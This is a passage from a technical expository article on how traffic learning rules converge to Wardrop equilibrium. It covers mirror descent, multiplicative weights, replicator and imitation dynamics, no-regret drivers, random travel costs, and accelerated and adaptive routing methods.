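| Multiplicative weights, even start | *n* ln(*dn*)/(ηε) | *mbdn* ln(*dn*)/ε |

*m* is the number of roads, *d* is the total number of routes across all populations, and λ is *mbd*. The bound for gradient descent is smaller because its estimate of the starting distance, γ, is smaller. Each population has only 1/*n* of the traffic, so the squared differences between two of its flows are small, and Chen and Lu can set γ to 2/*n*². For multiplicative weights they set γ to ln(*dn*), which doesn't shrink as the populations get smaller.

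That second estimate is much larger than necessary. If a population starts with an even split over *k* routes, no route in *q* can have more than *k* times its starting flow. Each logarithm in D is then at most ln *k*, and the flows that multiply the logarithms add up to 1/*n*, so the distance is at most (ln *k*)/*n*.

The value of λ is also too large for multiplicative weights. Let M be the sum of the absolute changes in flow over all routes. The total flow is fixed, so no road's load changes by more than M/2, and the total error is at most *mb*M²/8. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result about probability distributions, bounds M² by twice the distance that multiplicative weights uses. This gives λ = *mb*/4, regardless of the number of routes. For gradient descent, M² can be as large as 2*d* times the distance, which gives *mbd*/4.

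For ten populations with five routes each on a network of 20 roads, with *b* = 1 and a target gap of 0.01, the published bounds are 20,000 rounds for gradient descent and about 6.2 million for multiplicative weights. The better values of λ, together with the better starting distance for multiplicative weights, reduce these to 5,000 and about 800. Multiplicative weights now has the smaller bound, and the difference grows with the number of routes, because the bound for gradient descent contains *d* where the other contains ln *k*. In optimisation more generally, *mirror descent* can in some cases depend much less on the number of dimensions than gradient descent, as *Stochastic Composition Optimization of Functions without Lipschitz Continuous Gradient* (2022) notes. The faster published bound for gradient descent is therefore weak evidence that drivers who follow gradient descent would settle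 sooner.

Both bounds can be very loose for a particular game. In the two-road game, the gap falls below 0.01 after 4 rounds, but the formula for gradient descent gives a bound of 2/(0.5 × 0.01) = 400 rounds. Part of the difference arises because the formula uses 2 for the starting distance, which is actually 4/9 when all the traffic begins on road one. Using 4/9 lowers the bound to 89 rounds.

The rest comes from the shape of the potential. Lu, Freund and Nesterov (2016), in *Relatively-Smooth Convex Optimization by First-Order Methods, and Applications*, studied mirror descent on functions that are smooth relative to a chosen distance, which is the condition in Chen and Lu's proof. They obtained the same 1/T rate for convex functions. If the function also curves upwards by at least a fixed multiple of the distance, the gap shrinks by at least a constant factor per round. The potential of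 the two-road game curves upwards whichever way traffic moves, so it has this faster rate. In larger networks, Φ can be flat between different assignments of drivers that produce the same loads, in which case the second condition fails and the general theorem guarantees only the 1/T rate. Other algorithms can improve on the 1/T rate. *Routing in an Uncertain World* (2022) describes an accelerated form of multiplicative weights for fixed costs, as well as the ordinary form for costs that fluctuate at random.

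### Why the traffic stays near the minimum

Because Φ never rises, a gap that has fallen to ε stays at or below ε in every later round. This is last-iterate convergence. The guarantee for no-regret rules in general is weaker. *Learning Nash Equilibria in Congestion Games* (2014) proves that populations whose regret grows more slowly than time converge in the sense of Cesàro means, which still allows rare bad rounds.

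A small gap also means that the load on every road is close to its equilibrium value. Suppose the cost of each road rises by at least *a* per unit of load. If the loads differ from the equilibrium loads by Δₑ, then Φ exceeds its minimum by at least (a/2) Σₑ Δₑ², because rerouting away from an equilibrium saves nothing at the equilibrium costs, and the change in costs with load adds at least this much. So if Φ is within ε of its minimum, each road's load is within √(2ε/a) of its equilibrium value. After four rounds of the two-road game, this bound is 0.18, and the true distance is 0.10.

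The assignment of drivers to routes also converges. The left-hand side of the telescoping inequality is never negative, so the distance to every equilibrium *q*, weighted by the step sizes, cannot grow from one round to the next. Since the traffic comes arbitrarily close to at least one equilibrium, it converges to that one.

Li, Wang and Nie (2023), in *Wardrop Equilibrium Can Be Boundedly Rational*, proved this for multiplicative weights, which they present as a model of how travellers learn. In their model, travellers add up each route's past costs and choose routes with probabilities that fall exponentially in these totals. This is the same rule as multiplicative weights, because adding a cost to a route's total multiplies the route's weight by a factor. With a small enough constant step, the route choices converge to a Wardrop equilibrium from any start in which every route has some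 traffic.

Their model also resolves an objection to such equilibria that the economist John Harsanyi raised in 1973. At equilibrium in the two-road game, both roads cost the same, so no driver has a reason to choose road two with probability 2/3 rather than some other probability. If drivers changed their probabilities arbitrarily, the equilibrium would be lost. Under multiplicative weights, the probabilities depend on each road's accumulated cost, and these totals still differ after the daily costs have become equal. With a step of 0.5 and an even start, the total for road one ends up larger than the total for road two by (ln 2)/0.5, or about 1.39, which keeps twice as many drivers on road two.

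### From a small gap to nearly equal routes

Drivers don't see the potential, so the relevant measure is how much any of them could save by changing route. Chen and Lu prove that a gap of ε limits this saving. Suppose that a population uses a route that costs δ more than its cheapest route, and that an amount Δ = δ/(4*bm*) moves from that route to the cheapest one.

Neither route has more than *m* roads, and no road's cost changes by more than *b*Δ, so the cost of each route changes by at most *bm*Δ = δ/4. The dear route therefore still costs at least δ/2 more after the move. While the flow moves, each unit of it lowers Φ by the current cost difference, which is at least δ/2 throughout. The total reduction is at least Δ · δ/2 = δ²/(8*bm*). But Φ was only ε above its minimum, so it cannot fall by more than ε, and

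δ ≤ √(8*bm*ε).

After four rounds of the two-road game, with ε = 0.0078, *b* = 1 and *m* = 2, the formula limits the cost difference to 0.35, and the actual difference is 0.15. Because the limit depends on the square root of the gap ε, cutting the permitted cost difference to a tenth requires a gap a hundred times smaller, which takes a hundred times as many rounds under the 1/T bound.

Chen and Lu state this result for every used route, but the proof moves an amount Δ off the higher-cost route, so that route must carry at least Δ. A route with less traffic can cost much more than the formula allows. In an example from Li and colleagues, three units of traffic choose among links that cost y, y + 1 and y + 2.25. At equilibrium, the first two links carry 2 units and 1 unit and cost 2 each, and the third is empty because it would cost 2.25. Multiplicative weights never empties a route. With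 the parameters that Li and colleagues use, the third link's traffic shrinks by about 6 per cent a day relative to the others once the traffic is near equilibrium. When the third link carries 0.001 and the other two have equal costs, the gap in Φ is about 0.00025. The formula then allows a cost difference of 0.08, but the third link costs 0.25 more than the others.

The proof still limits how many drivers can be on such a route. Moving all of its flow, *f*, lowers Φ by at least *f*δ/2, so *f* is at most 2ε/δ, which is 0.002 in the example. So every route is either within √(8*bm*ε) of the best one or carries almost no traffic.

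Chen and Lu also bound the average travel cost. They assume that a road's cost is zero when it is empty and that its slope always lies between *a* and *b*. The total travel cost of any flow then lies between (1 + a/b) and (1 + b/a) times its potential, and the ratio of these two factors is b/a. Since the traffic has nearly the lowest possible potential, its average cost can't be much more than b/a times the lowest possible average cost. The exact bound is

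(b/a) · (1 + 2*m*ε/a).

This bound compares the steepest road with the shallowest, and it can be very loose. In the two-road game, b/a is 2, but the equilibrium has the lowest possible total travel cost because both roads' costs are proportional to load, which makes total travel cost exactly twice the potential. If the cost of road two were y/100, the bound would be about 100 and the equilibrium would still be optimal.

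### What the theorem needs

The first requirement is a convex potential, but the potential may not be convex if roads get faster as they fill up. Unequal delays between roads can mean that no potential exists at all. Li and colleagues show that multiplicative weights still converges in their model if the delays are not too unequal.

The potential must also be smooth, so costs can't rise arbitrarily steeply. A road whose delay grows without limit as it approaches its capacity has no finite *b*. But smoothness depends on how distance is measured. Suppose one population chooses among parallel roads, each with a cost equal to the square root of its load. The slope is infinite at zero load, so no λ works for gradient descent. Multiplicative weights works with λ = ½, because the distance it uses also grows very quickly when an almost empty road gains traffic.

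Steps must be small. If the step in the two-road game is much too large, traffic swings from one road to the other and doesn't settle. The limit of 1/λ depends on the whole network and on the units of cost, since measuring in seconds instead of minutes makes λ sixty times as large. In *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026) object that the guarantee depends on steps scaled to the largest possible congestion, which ordinary drivers cannot know.

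The later version of Chen and Lu's paper allows steps that are too large. It replaces *d* in λ = *mbd* with the largest number of a population's own routes that any one of its routes overlaps, counting itself. The proof leaves out the effect that populations have on one another. Suppose ten equal populations all choose between the two roads of the example. The later formula gives λ = 2 and allows steps of 0.5. But all ten populations react to the same cost difference, so together they move ten times as much traffic as a single population would. If 0.4 of the traffic starts on road one, spread evenly over the populations, the flow there goes to 0.15, then 0.84, then alternates between 0 and 1. With the 2014 value, λ = 40, the same traffic converges.

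Steps can also shrink too quickly. Li and colleagues prove convergence when steps fall towards zero, provided their sum is infinite. If the sum is finite, travellers stop adjusting while costs still differ, and traffic generally settles away from the equilibrium.

Drivers must see the cost of every route, and the cost functions must not change. If drivers see only the cost of the route they took, they have to estimate the rest of the gradient, and Chen and Lu propose a separate algorithm for this. If the cost functions change, the minimum of Φ moves, so a flow near the old minimum may be far from the new one.

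Finally, convergence requires every driver who changes route to use a rule of this kind. Drivers who never change route only add a fixed load to some roads, so the game among the others still has a potential. But drivers who jump to whichever route the board showed as fastest can disrupt convergence, because they behave like a population with an unlimited step size.

Chen and Lu argue that selfish drivers have a reason to adopt mirror descent, because it leaves them with no regret even if cost functions vary over time. To show this, they first suppose that each road's cost stops rising beyond its current load. The current costs are then the costs a driver would face after switching, so the usual no-regret proof applies. The true cost of switching is at least as high, so the result still holds without that assumption.

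No regret is a modest standard, though. Road two is faster than road one in every round of the two-road game, so a driver who always took it would have done better than the average driver. The total advantage is about 2 however long play continues, so the average advantage per round shrinks to zero. But the advantage is largest in the early rounds, and if every driver tried to gain it at once, they would all crowd onto road two.

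## Drivers who copy faster drivers

Drivers who have no bulletin board can still learn from one another. Suppose drivers making the same trip meet in random pairs and compare travel costs, and the one with the higher cost sometimes switches to the other's route. Neither driver needs to know the cost functions, or anything about routes that nobody takes. A continuous flow of such drivers follows the replicator equation, which Taylor and Jonker introduced in 1978 to describe how genotypes spread through a population. Fischer and Vöcking applied this evolutionary approach to traffic in *On the Evolution of Selfish Routing* (2004).

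### The replicator equation

Take one population of size 1, with a share xᵣ of its drivers on route *r*. Each driver meets another at random about once per unit of time. If their costs differ, the driver who pays more switches with a probability equal to the difference, in units that keep it below 1. Meetings between drivers on routes *q* and *r* happen at a rate proportional to x_q·xᵣ, so the net flow from *q* to *r* is x_q·xᵣ(c_q − cᵣ), which is negative if *r* costs more. Adding this up over all routes *q*, as *Learning Nash Equilibria in Congestion Games* does, gives

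dxᵣ/dt = xᵣ(c̄ − cᵣ),

where c̄ = Σ x_q·c_q is the average cost that drivers pay. A route gains traffic if it costs less than the average. It gains faster if it already has many drivers, because there are more of them to copy.

If traffic in the two-road game of the previous section starts evenly split, road one costs 0.5 and road two costs 0.25, so the average cost is 0.375. Road one costs 0.125 more than the average, so it loses traffic at a rate of 0.5 × 0.125 = 0.0625 per unit of time.

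Multiplicative weights with very small steps leads to the same equation. When η is small, the factor e^(−ηcᵣ) is close to 1 − ηcᵣ, and the weights add up to about 1 − ηc̄ before rescaling. Rescaling therefore turns xᵣ into roughly xᵣ[1 + η(c̄ − cᵣ)], which is what the replicator equation's current rate would produce in time η. If 0.8 of the traffic is on road one and η is 0.1, multiplicative weights moves that share to 0.7886 and the replicator rate gives 0.7888. With η = 1 the two figures are 0.665 and 0.688, so the equation approximates large steps poorly. *Learning Nash Equilibria in Congestion Games* uses this connection to prove that multiplicative weights converges if the steps shrink towards zero at a suitable rate. The daily flows then track solutions of the equation ever more closely.

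### The potential and the variance of cost

Since the cost of a route is the partial derivative of Beckmann's potential, the potential changes at the rate

dΦ/dt = Σᵣ cᵣ · dxᵣ/dt = Σᵣ cᵣxᵣ(c̄ − cᵣ) = c̄² − Σᵣ xᵣcᵣ².

The right-hand side is minus the variance of cost across drivers, which is the average squared difference between a driver's cost and the average cost. At the even split, every driver's cost is 0.125 away from the average, so Φ falls at a rate of 0.125², or about 0.016. With several populations, each contributes its own variance multiplied by its size and, as *Balancing Traffic in Networks* (Mertikopoulos and Moustakas, 2009) shows, by how fast its drivers adjust.

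Unlike mirror descent, these dynamics need no limit on the speed of adjustment, because in continuous time drivers never act on an old cost. The identity does not require a convex potential either. Φ stops falling only when the variance is zero in every population, so that all the routes a population uses have the same cost.

### Routes that nobody uses

Equal costs on the used routes do not guarantee an equilibrium, because an unused route may have a lower cost. If all the traffic in the two-road game starts on road one, every driver has a cost of 1, while the empty road two has a cost of 0. Nobody switches, because there is no driver on road two to copy. In general, a resting point of the replicator equation is a Wardrop equilibrium of the game restricted to the routes in use.

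The trap is unstable, since a few drivers on road two are enough to break it. If one driver in a hundred starts there, half the traffic is on road two after about 7 units of time. If only one in a million does, it takes about 16. Each tenfold cut in the starting share adds about 2.3 units, because the number of drivers on road two grows exponentially at first.

It is therefore sufficient that every route has some traffic at the start. The proof uses the distance from multiplicative weights, D(q, x) = Σᵣ qᵣ ln(qᵣ/xᵣ), where *q* is an equilibrium. Under the replicator equation,

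dD/dt = −Σᵣ cᵣ(xᵣ − qᵣ) ≤ −[Φ(x) − Φ(q)].

The inequality follows from convexity, so the distance keeps falling until the traffic reaches an equilibrium. The distance starts finite but would be infinite at any state where a route used by *q* is empty, so traffic that starts on every route cannot end up in a trap. Since Φ never rises, the inequality also implies that after time T, Φ exceeds its minimum by at most the starting distance divided by T. If traffic starts evenly spread over *k* routes, this bound is (ln *k*)/T, which does not depend on a step size.

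When drivers copy faster drivers, traffic converges to a single assignment of drivers to routes, even if several assignments produce the equilibrium loads, for the same reason as under mirror descent. Mertikopoulos and Moustakas proved this and point out that earlier analyses had overlooked the case of several assignments.

If some routes start empty, traffic converges to an equilibrium of the game without those routes. This is also an equilibrium of the full game if the full game has an equilibrium that uses only routes drivers take at the start, because Φ then has the same minimum in both games.

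### Sandholm's condition

The replicator equation is one of many rules that lower the potential. Sandholm identified a general condition for this, called positive correlation. Whenever traffic moves, its movement must be positively correlated with payoffs, which in terms of cost means

Σᵣ cᵣ · dxᵣ/dt < 0.

The sum is the rate at which Φ changes, so any rule that meets the condition lowers Φ whenever traffic is shifting between routes. Individual drivers may switch to slower routes, as long as the sum is negative. The replicator equation meets the condition because its sum is minus the variance.

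Positive correlation guarantees that traffic approaches the set of resting points. It also makes the set of Wardrop equilibria stable, meaning that traffic starting near the set stays near it. But it does not guarantee that the resting points are equilibria, so Sandholm added a second condition, noncomplacency, which requires traffic to keep shifting between routes unless it is at an equilibrium. With both conditions, traffic approaches the set of equilibria from any start. The replicator equation does not satisfy noncomplacency.

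A small change to the rule fixes this, which is to have drivers compare their route with one picked at random from a map and again switch with a probability equal to the saving. A driver who could save *s* switches at a rate proportional to *s*, and the switch lowers Φ in proportion to *s*, so Φ falls at a rate proportional to the sum of squared savings over all drivers and routes. This rate is zero only if nobody can save anything. However, drivers must now know the map and be able to find out how long an empty route would take.

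Neither condition determines how long convergence takes or guarantees that traffic settles at a single point. Mertikopoulos and Moustakas give a non-traffic example of a path that spirals toward a circle of resting points and keeps going round it forever, more and more slowly.

### How fast copying works

Mertikopoulos and Moustakas (2012), in *Selfish routing revisited*, report that almost every path of the replicator equation converges to an equilibrium at an exponential rate, much faster than the 1/T bound. In the two-road game, once the traffic is close to equilibrium, the remaining distance shrinks by about 28 per cent per unit of time.

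A proof in *Reward-Rate Congestion Games and Replicator–Dinkelbach Dynamics* (Abdelraouf, Srivastava and Gupta, 2026) explains such a rate. If the potential curves upwards in every direction, its gap above the minimum is at least a fixed multiple of the squared distance from equilibrium. Near an equilibrium that uses every route, D is also roughly proportional to the squared distance. D therefore falls at a rate proportional to itself, so it decays exponentially.

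The argument breaks down if an equilibrium leaves a road empty even though it would be exactly as fast as the used ones. Suppose the travel time on road one equals its load, and the travel time on road two is 1 plus its load. With one unit of traffic, everyone takes road one at equilibrium, and both roads have a travel time of 1. A small share *y* on road two then shrinks at a rate of about 2y², so after a long time *t* it is about 1/(2t). Each halving takes twice as long as the one before, so convergence in such games is not exponential.

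Abdelraouf and colleagues wanted to prove convergence for a game that has no potential. Their agents, such as robots in a search-and-rescue team, choose tasks to maximise reward per unit of time, and this ratio generally does not fit Rosenthal's construction. Putting a fixed price on time restores a potential, because reward minus price times time adds up across resources. In the version with a continuous population, agents respond to their marginal effect on the team's total, so they seek the team's optimum rather than a selfish one. For any fixed price, replicator dynamics converges from any starting point where every task has some agents. If the price moves slowly towards the team's current reward rate, the combined system converges exponentially to the best rate, but the theorem covers only starts near the optimum.

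Random delays weaken these results. Mertikopoulos and Moustakas added noise to the delay on every road. If each population has one route that is strictly faster than its others at equilibrium, that equilibrium stays stable however strong the noise, at least for traffic that starts nearby. An equilibrium that splits a population over several routes is generally no longer a resting point. If different assignments of drivers to routes always produce different loads on the roads, and drivers adjust slowly enough, the long-run average of the traffic still lies near an equilibrium.

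### Sampling in rounds

*Fast Convergence to Wardrop Equilibria by Adaptive Sampling Methods* (Fischer, Räcke and Vöcking, 2010) studies drivers who adjust their routes in rounds. In each round, a driver samples an alternative route and switches with a probability that depends on how much travel time it would save. The driver usually copies other drivers by sampling routes in proportion to their use, but occasionally samples without regard to use, which keeps drivers from getting stuck on the routes already in use. If all drivers make the same trip, the time to reach an approximate equilibrium is polynomial in the precision required and in the length of the game's description.

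Copying matters because a network can have far more routes than roads. Thirty-one junctions in a row, with two roads from each to the next, give more than a billion routes. Suppose a billion routes carry equal traffic, and the delay on one is always 0.5 lower than on the rest. If drivers sample all routes with equal probability, half of them take about 1.4 billion units of time to find it. If they copy one another, they find it faster as more of them use it, and half have found it after about 41 units. Fischer and colleagues proved more generally that sampling with fixed probabilities can slow convergence by a factor exponential in the size of the network.

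Copying also limits crowding, because the expected number of drivers who join a route is at most its current load times the probability of switching. A nearly empty road therefore does not suddenly fill up. The relevant quantity is then elasticity, the percentage by which cost rises when load rises by 1 per cent. A road whose cost is a thousand times its load has the same elasticity, 1, as a road whose cost equals its load. According to Fischer's *Dynamic Selfish Routing* (2007), elasticity is the parameter that limits the speed of convergence, and the bounds on convergence time depend only logarithmically on the steepest slope, whereas earlier bounds grew in proportion to it.

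Drivers must still switch routes cautiously when elasticity is high. If travel time grows with the tenth power of load, 10 per cent more traffic on a route raises its travel time by 159 per cent, while 1 per cent more raises it by about 10 per cent. Fischer also turned these policies into a protocol for internet routers, which continuously adjust how they split traffic among the next routers along the path. In simulations with individual data packets and realistic web traffic, the protocol converged quickly and raised throughput.

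### Finitely many imitators

With a finite number of drivers, too many may by chance copy the same person at once. In *Concurrent Imitation Dynamics in Congestion Games* (2008), Ackermann, Fischer and colleagues designed a rule for this case. In each round, all drivers simultaneously pick another driver at random and calculate what their own travel time would be if they joined that driver's route. If switching would reduce their travel time by more than a fixed threshold, they switch with a probability proportional to the percentage reduction, divided by the elasticity.

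Rosenthal's potential can rise in an unlucky round, but it falls on average until nobody can gain more than the threshold by copying. The proof adds up the time each switching driver would save by switching alone, and shows that when they all switch at once, the potential still falls by at least half of that total in expectation. This requires the constant in the switching probability to be below about 1/6,000. With an elasticity of 1, a driver who meets someone on a route that would halve their travel time then switches less than about once in 12,000 such meetings. The theorem shows how convergence time scales, but it is little help in estimating how long real imitators would take.

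The number of rounds needed to reach a state where copying no longer helps can grow with the size of the costs, not just with their number of digits. Ackermann and colleagues obtained a much better bound for reaching states in which all but a small fraction of players have costs close to the average. If the highest possible route cost is fixed, the expected time grows only with the logarithm of the number of players and does not depend on the number of routes. However, this standard only compares players with one another, so it is met even when everyone is on the same bad route.

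Imitation can be far slower when players move one at a time. In some symmetric networks with linear costs, if players copy for any saving at all, every sequence of imitations from a certain starting state is exponentially long. Under the simultaneous rule, players copy only when the saving exceeds a threshold, which in these games is so high that almost every state counts as stable.

Finite groups can also permanently stop using a route. In the game of two balls and two bins, two players who share a link can only copy each other, so they never try the other one. A route can also be lost if all its users leave in the same round. Ackermann and colleagues showed that such a loss is very unlikely over a polynomial number of rounds when each player chooses a single link and empty links have zero cost. If costs are also linear, the expected cost of the state that imitators reach is within a constant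 factor of the optimum. To guarantee a Nash equilibrium in the long run, players must occasionally sample routes directly instead of copying other players.

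## Drivers with low regret on steady and fluctuating roads

The results about mirror descent and copying hold only for drivers who use those rules. In *Routing Without Regret*, Blum, Even-Dar and Ligett let each driver use a different rule, as long as every driver's average regret shrinks towards zero. Such rules exist even for drivers who learn only the cost of the route they took. Blum and colleagues proved that a continuous flow of these drivers is close to a Wardrop equilibrium on most days. How long this takes depends on the regret and on the slope of the steepest cost function.

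### How low regret limits the potential

The shortest argument uses the convexity of Beckmann's potential. Let xᵗ be the flow on day *t* and *q* an equilibrium. Φ lies on or above its tangents, so

Φ(xᵗ) − Φ(q) ≤ Σᵣ cᵣ(xᵗ) · (xᵗᵣ − qᵣ).

The right-hand side is what drivers paid on day *t*, minus what they would have paid at that day's costs if they had spread out as in *q*. Now average both sides over many days. Spreading out as in *q* every day costs at least as much as sending each group along its best single route, so the right-hand side averages to no more than the drivers' average regret. With one unit of traffic in total,

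average gap between Φ and its minimum ≤ average regret per day.

Walid Krichene, Benjamin Drighès and Alexandre Bayen give this proof in *Learning Nash Equilibria in Congestion Games*. The gap is never negative, so if its average is small, it is small on most days. If the average regret is 0.0001, the gap can exceed 0.01 on at most one day in a hundred.

In the two-road game, where road one costs its load and road two costs half its load, suppose road one's share alternates between δ above and δ below its equilibrium value of 1/3. The average flow is the equilibrium flow, and each road costs 1/3 on average. But each road has the most drivers on the days when it costs the most, so the average driver's cost is 1/3 + 1.5δ². Drivers' regret is therefore 1.5δ² per day, twice the gap between Φ and its minimum. If their average regret shrinks to zero, they can't keep alternating by a fixed δ.

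### Why steep roads matter

Blum and colleagues measure how far a day's flow is from equilibrium by the average travel time that drivers could save by taking the fastest route, given that day's travel times. If this average is 0.01, at most a tenth of the traffic can save more than 0.1.

A small gap in Φ implies small savings only if no road's cost rises too steeply. In an example from Blum and colleagues, one road has zero cost up to a load of 1/3 and another up to a load of 2/3, and beyond that load each road's cost jumps almost at once to 1. At equilibrium, the traffic splits to match these loads and every driver's cost is zero. If instead the first road carries slightly too much on even days and the second on odd days, each road's average cost is ½. The average driver's cost is also about ½, so there is almost no regret. Yet every day at least a third of the traffic has a cost of 1 while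 the other road's cost is zero.

Blum and colleagues' own proof relies on costs rising with load instead of on the potential. Since roads cost most when they are busiest, drivers' total cost is at least what it would be if the average flow had travelled every day. The excess grows as loads and costs vary more. But the average flow cannot do better than the best fixed routes, so the excess is at most the regret. If the cost functions have limited slopes, low regret therefore means that road costs hardly change from day to day and that the flow on most days resembles the average flow, which is near equilibrium.

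The bound requires very low regret. To keep the average saving from exceeding ε on more than a fraction ε of days, the regret must be at most about ε⁴/(sm⁴ + s²n²), where *m* is the number of roads, no route has more than *n* roads, and no slope exceeds *s*.

The potential gives a better bound. In the analysis of mirror descent, moving traffic from a higher-cost route to a lower-cost one showed that a large cost difference requires a large gap in Φ. Similarly, moving a share G/(*ms*) of the traffic on every route to its lowest-cost alternative shows that the gap is at least G²/(2*ms*) if drivers could save G on average. Days with an average saving above ε therefore have a gap above ε²/(2*ms*). If the regret is at most ε³/(2*ms*), such days make up at most a fraction ε of all days.

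With 20 roads, slopes of at most 1 and ε = 0.1, this allows a regret of 0.000025 per day, while the bound from Blum and colleagues allows about 0.0000000006. If the 20 roads run in parallel and have travel times of at most 1, the standard regret bound for multiplicative weights takes about 2.4 billion days to fall even to the larger figure. These are worst-case figures, and Blum and colleagues suspected that theirs could be improved.

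### Bad days can return at any time

A driver's average regret can shrink while total regret grows. If costs are at most 1 and total regret may grow as the square root of the number of days, a driver may have a total regret of 1,000 after a million days. That is enough for a thousand very bad days, which could be the most recent thousand, so low regret limits how often bad days occur but not when they occur.

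Such days can occur because drivers who learn only from their own trips must occasionally try routes that look bad, and they may all do so on the same day. But Blum and colleagues show that no driver is permanently unlucky, because on most days each driver's expected travel time is close to that of the best route.

Total travel cost is also limited, even if a road's cost rises steeply with traffic. If costs are linear, the long-run average cost is at most 4/3 of the lowest possible average.

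For the flow itself to converge, the rule must meet some further condition. Krichene and Bayen, in *Robust Convergence of Distributed Routing with Heterogeneous Population Dynamics*, observe that it is enough for Φ never to rise after some day. If its average also tends to the minimum, Φ itself must do the same. Mirror descent with small constant steps meets this condition, which is how Chen and Lu obtained last-iterate convergence.

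*Learning Nash Equilibria in Congestion Games* gives a condition that allows Φ to rise occasionally. Krichene, Drighès and Bayen give day *t* a weight γₜ. The weights fall towards zero, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite. If regret measured with these weights is small relative to their sum, the weighted average of the flows converges to the set of equilibria. The daily flows also converge, except on a set of days whose share of the total weight shrinks to zero.

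To bring those days in as well, they require the traffic to follow the replicator equation approximately:

change in xᵣ on day *t* = γₜ · [ xᵣ(c̄ − cᵣ)/ρ + Uᵣ ].

Here c̄ is the drivers' average cost, ρ is an upper limit on route costs and Uᵣ is an error. The errors may be random, but they must cancel out in the long run. More exactly, over any stretch of days whose weights add up to a fixed amount, the weighted sum of the errors must approach zero as the stretch moves later. Under multiplicative weights with step γₜ, the error is roughly proportional to γₜ, so the condition holds.

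The proof combines this condition with low regret. Because the traffic tracks the replicator equation ever more closely, Φ settles at its value at one of the equation's resting points. That point could leave a faster route with almost no traffic. But low regret makes the average of Φ tend to its minimum, so Φ must settle at that minimum.

The theorem gives no rate of convergence and assumes that all populations use the same weights γₜ. The simplest way to satisfy its condition is for all drivers in a population to start with the same probabilities and use the same rule, which allows them much less freedom than low regret alone.

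### Travel times that vary at random

Weather, accidents and road works also affect travel times. *Fast Routing under Uncertainty* (Vu, Antonakopoulos and Mertikopoulos, 2021) models this with a navigation service that decides each day how to spread drivers over routes. The day's conditions then arise at random, independently of earlier days, and the service observes the travel time on every road.

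The target is a mean equilibrium, in which every used route has the lowest expected cost among the routes available to the same drivers. Suppose that, in the two-road game, road two costs a quarter of its load on dry days and three quarters on wet days, and that dry and wet days are equally likely. Its expected cost is still half its load, so one third of the traffic takes road one at the mean equilibrium. Road one always costs 1/3, while road two costs 1/6 on dry days and 1/2 on wet days. Road two is therefore faster when it is dry and road one when it is wet, but drivers who must choose before they know the weather gain nothing on average by switching.

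The average of the potential over all conditions is a potential for the expected costs, just as Φ is for fixed costs, so its minimisers are the mean equilibria. The costs the service observes equal the gradient of this average potential plus an error with mean zero.

The low-regret argument still works because the service chooses the flow before chance determines the conditions, so the errors cancel in expectation. Under multiplicative weights with suitable steps, the average regret after T rounds is proportional to √(ln P)/√T, where P is the number of routes, and the expected gap at the average flow is at most of this size. If the steps shrink as 1/√t, the service doesn't need to know T in advance, but the bound from Vu and colleagues has an extra factor of about ln T. No method can in general improve on the 1/√T rate when costs are this noisy.

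With a constant step size, the traffic would never settle. In the rain game, gradient descent with a step of 0.5 moves about 4 per cent of all traffic to road one on a wet day, even if the split was already at the mean equilibrium. Smaller steps reduce this disturbance but slow the approach to equilibrium.

These bounds apply to the average flow, which the traffic on any given day may not resemble. Krichene and Bayen instead bound the expected gap of the daily flow. Each population can use its own form of mirror descent and its own α, with steps that shrink as t^(−α). Apart from a logarithmic factor, the gap shrinks at least as fast as t to the power −min(smallest α, 1 − largest α). The bound shrinks fastest, as 1/√t, when every population uses α = ½. In their simulation, one population has α = 0.1 and the other α = 0.5, so the bound shrinks as t^(−0.1) and takes about a thousand times as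 many days to halve. *Convergence of heterogeneous distributed learning in stochastic routing games* (2015) proves that if all players use the same steps, their joint strategy converges to the set of equilibria with probability 1.

### Acceleration on steady roads

On roads with fixed cost functions, a service can improve on the 1/√T rate. Chen and Lu's small constant steps achieve 1/T, and accelerated methods, which Yurii Nesterov introduced in 1983, achieve 1/T².

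The accelerated form of multiplicative weights that Vu and colleagues describe gives each route a score that sums its past costs, with the cost on day *t* weighted roughly in proportion to *t*. Each day, the service turns the scores into an exploratory flow and mixes it into a running average, giving the newest flow a weight of about 2/*t*. It then routes drivers by a mixture of the exploratory flow and the average, and adds the observed costs to the scores.

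An ordinary step must be small because costs change as traffic moves. The exploratory flow can react much more strongly because only a small part of it enters the average. In the next round, a cost difference moves the average about as far as an ordinary step would. It keeps moving the average in later rounds because the exploratory flow stays where the difference pushed it. If cost differences favour the same roads round after round, these movements add up, an effect called momentum in optimisation.

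For one unit of traffic between two points, the gap after T rounds is at most

4*K*L · ln P / (T − 1)²,

where K is the number of roads on the longest route and L is the steepest slope. The chain of 31 junctions from the previous section has 60 roads and about a billion routes. If its slopes are at most 1, the bound after 1,001 rounds is about 0.0025, while the 1/T bound for ordinary multiplicative weights is about 0.31.

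This method fails when costs are random. Momentum builds up only if successive costs agree, and later costs count more, so a day of bad weather affects the scores more the later it comes. In Vu and colleagues' simulation of a network with 3,366 routes and random errors in the observed costs, the accelerated method never converged, but ordinary multiplicative weights did.

Another drawback of the accelerated method is that the service must know the steepest slope to choose its steps. On a model of the Sioux Falls road network, the method started slowly or even diverged when the steps were badly chosen. In addition, the 1/T² bound applies to the running average, which the service never uses to route anyone.

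### A method for both kinds of road

Vu and colleagues' method, AdaWeight, achieves both rates without being given the slopes, the amount of randomness or the number of rounds. In each round it tries a test flow and then a recommended flow, and observes the costs under both. Its step gets smaller as the differences between the two sets of costs add up over the rounds. On steady roads these differences die out, so the step stays above some positive level and momentum can build. Random conditions keep adding to the total, so the step keeps shrinking and dampens the noise.

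The fuller version of the work, *Routing in an Uncertain World*, combines the two cases in one bound on the expected gap, which is proportional to

(ln P)^(3/2) · (σ/√T + 1/T²).

Here σ is the most that random conditions can move a road's cost from its mean. If σ is 0.001 and we ignore constants, the noise term becomes the larger one after about 100 rounds. The bound applies to the flow the service actually recommends in round T.

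| Method | Steady roads | Random conditions | Flow that the bound covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative weights, shrinking steps | 1/√T | 1/√T | Average over rounds |
| Multiplicative weights, small constant steps | 1/T | No guarantee of settling | Daily flow |
| Accelerated multiplicative weights | 1/T² | Fails to converge | Running average, never routed |
| AdaWeight | 1/T² | 1/√T | Recommended flow |

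### Why the logarithm of the number of routes matters

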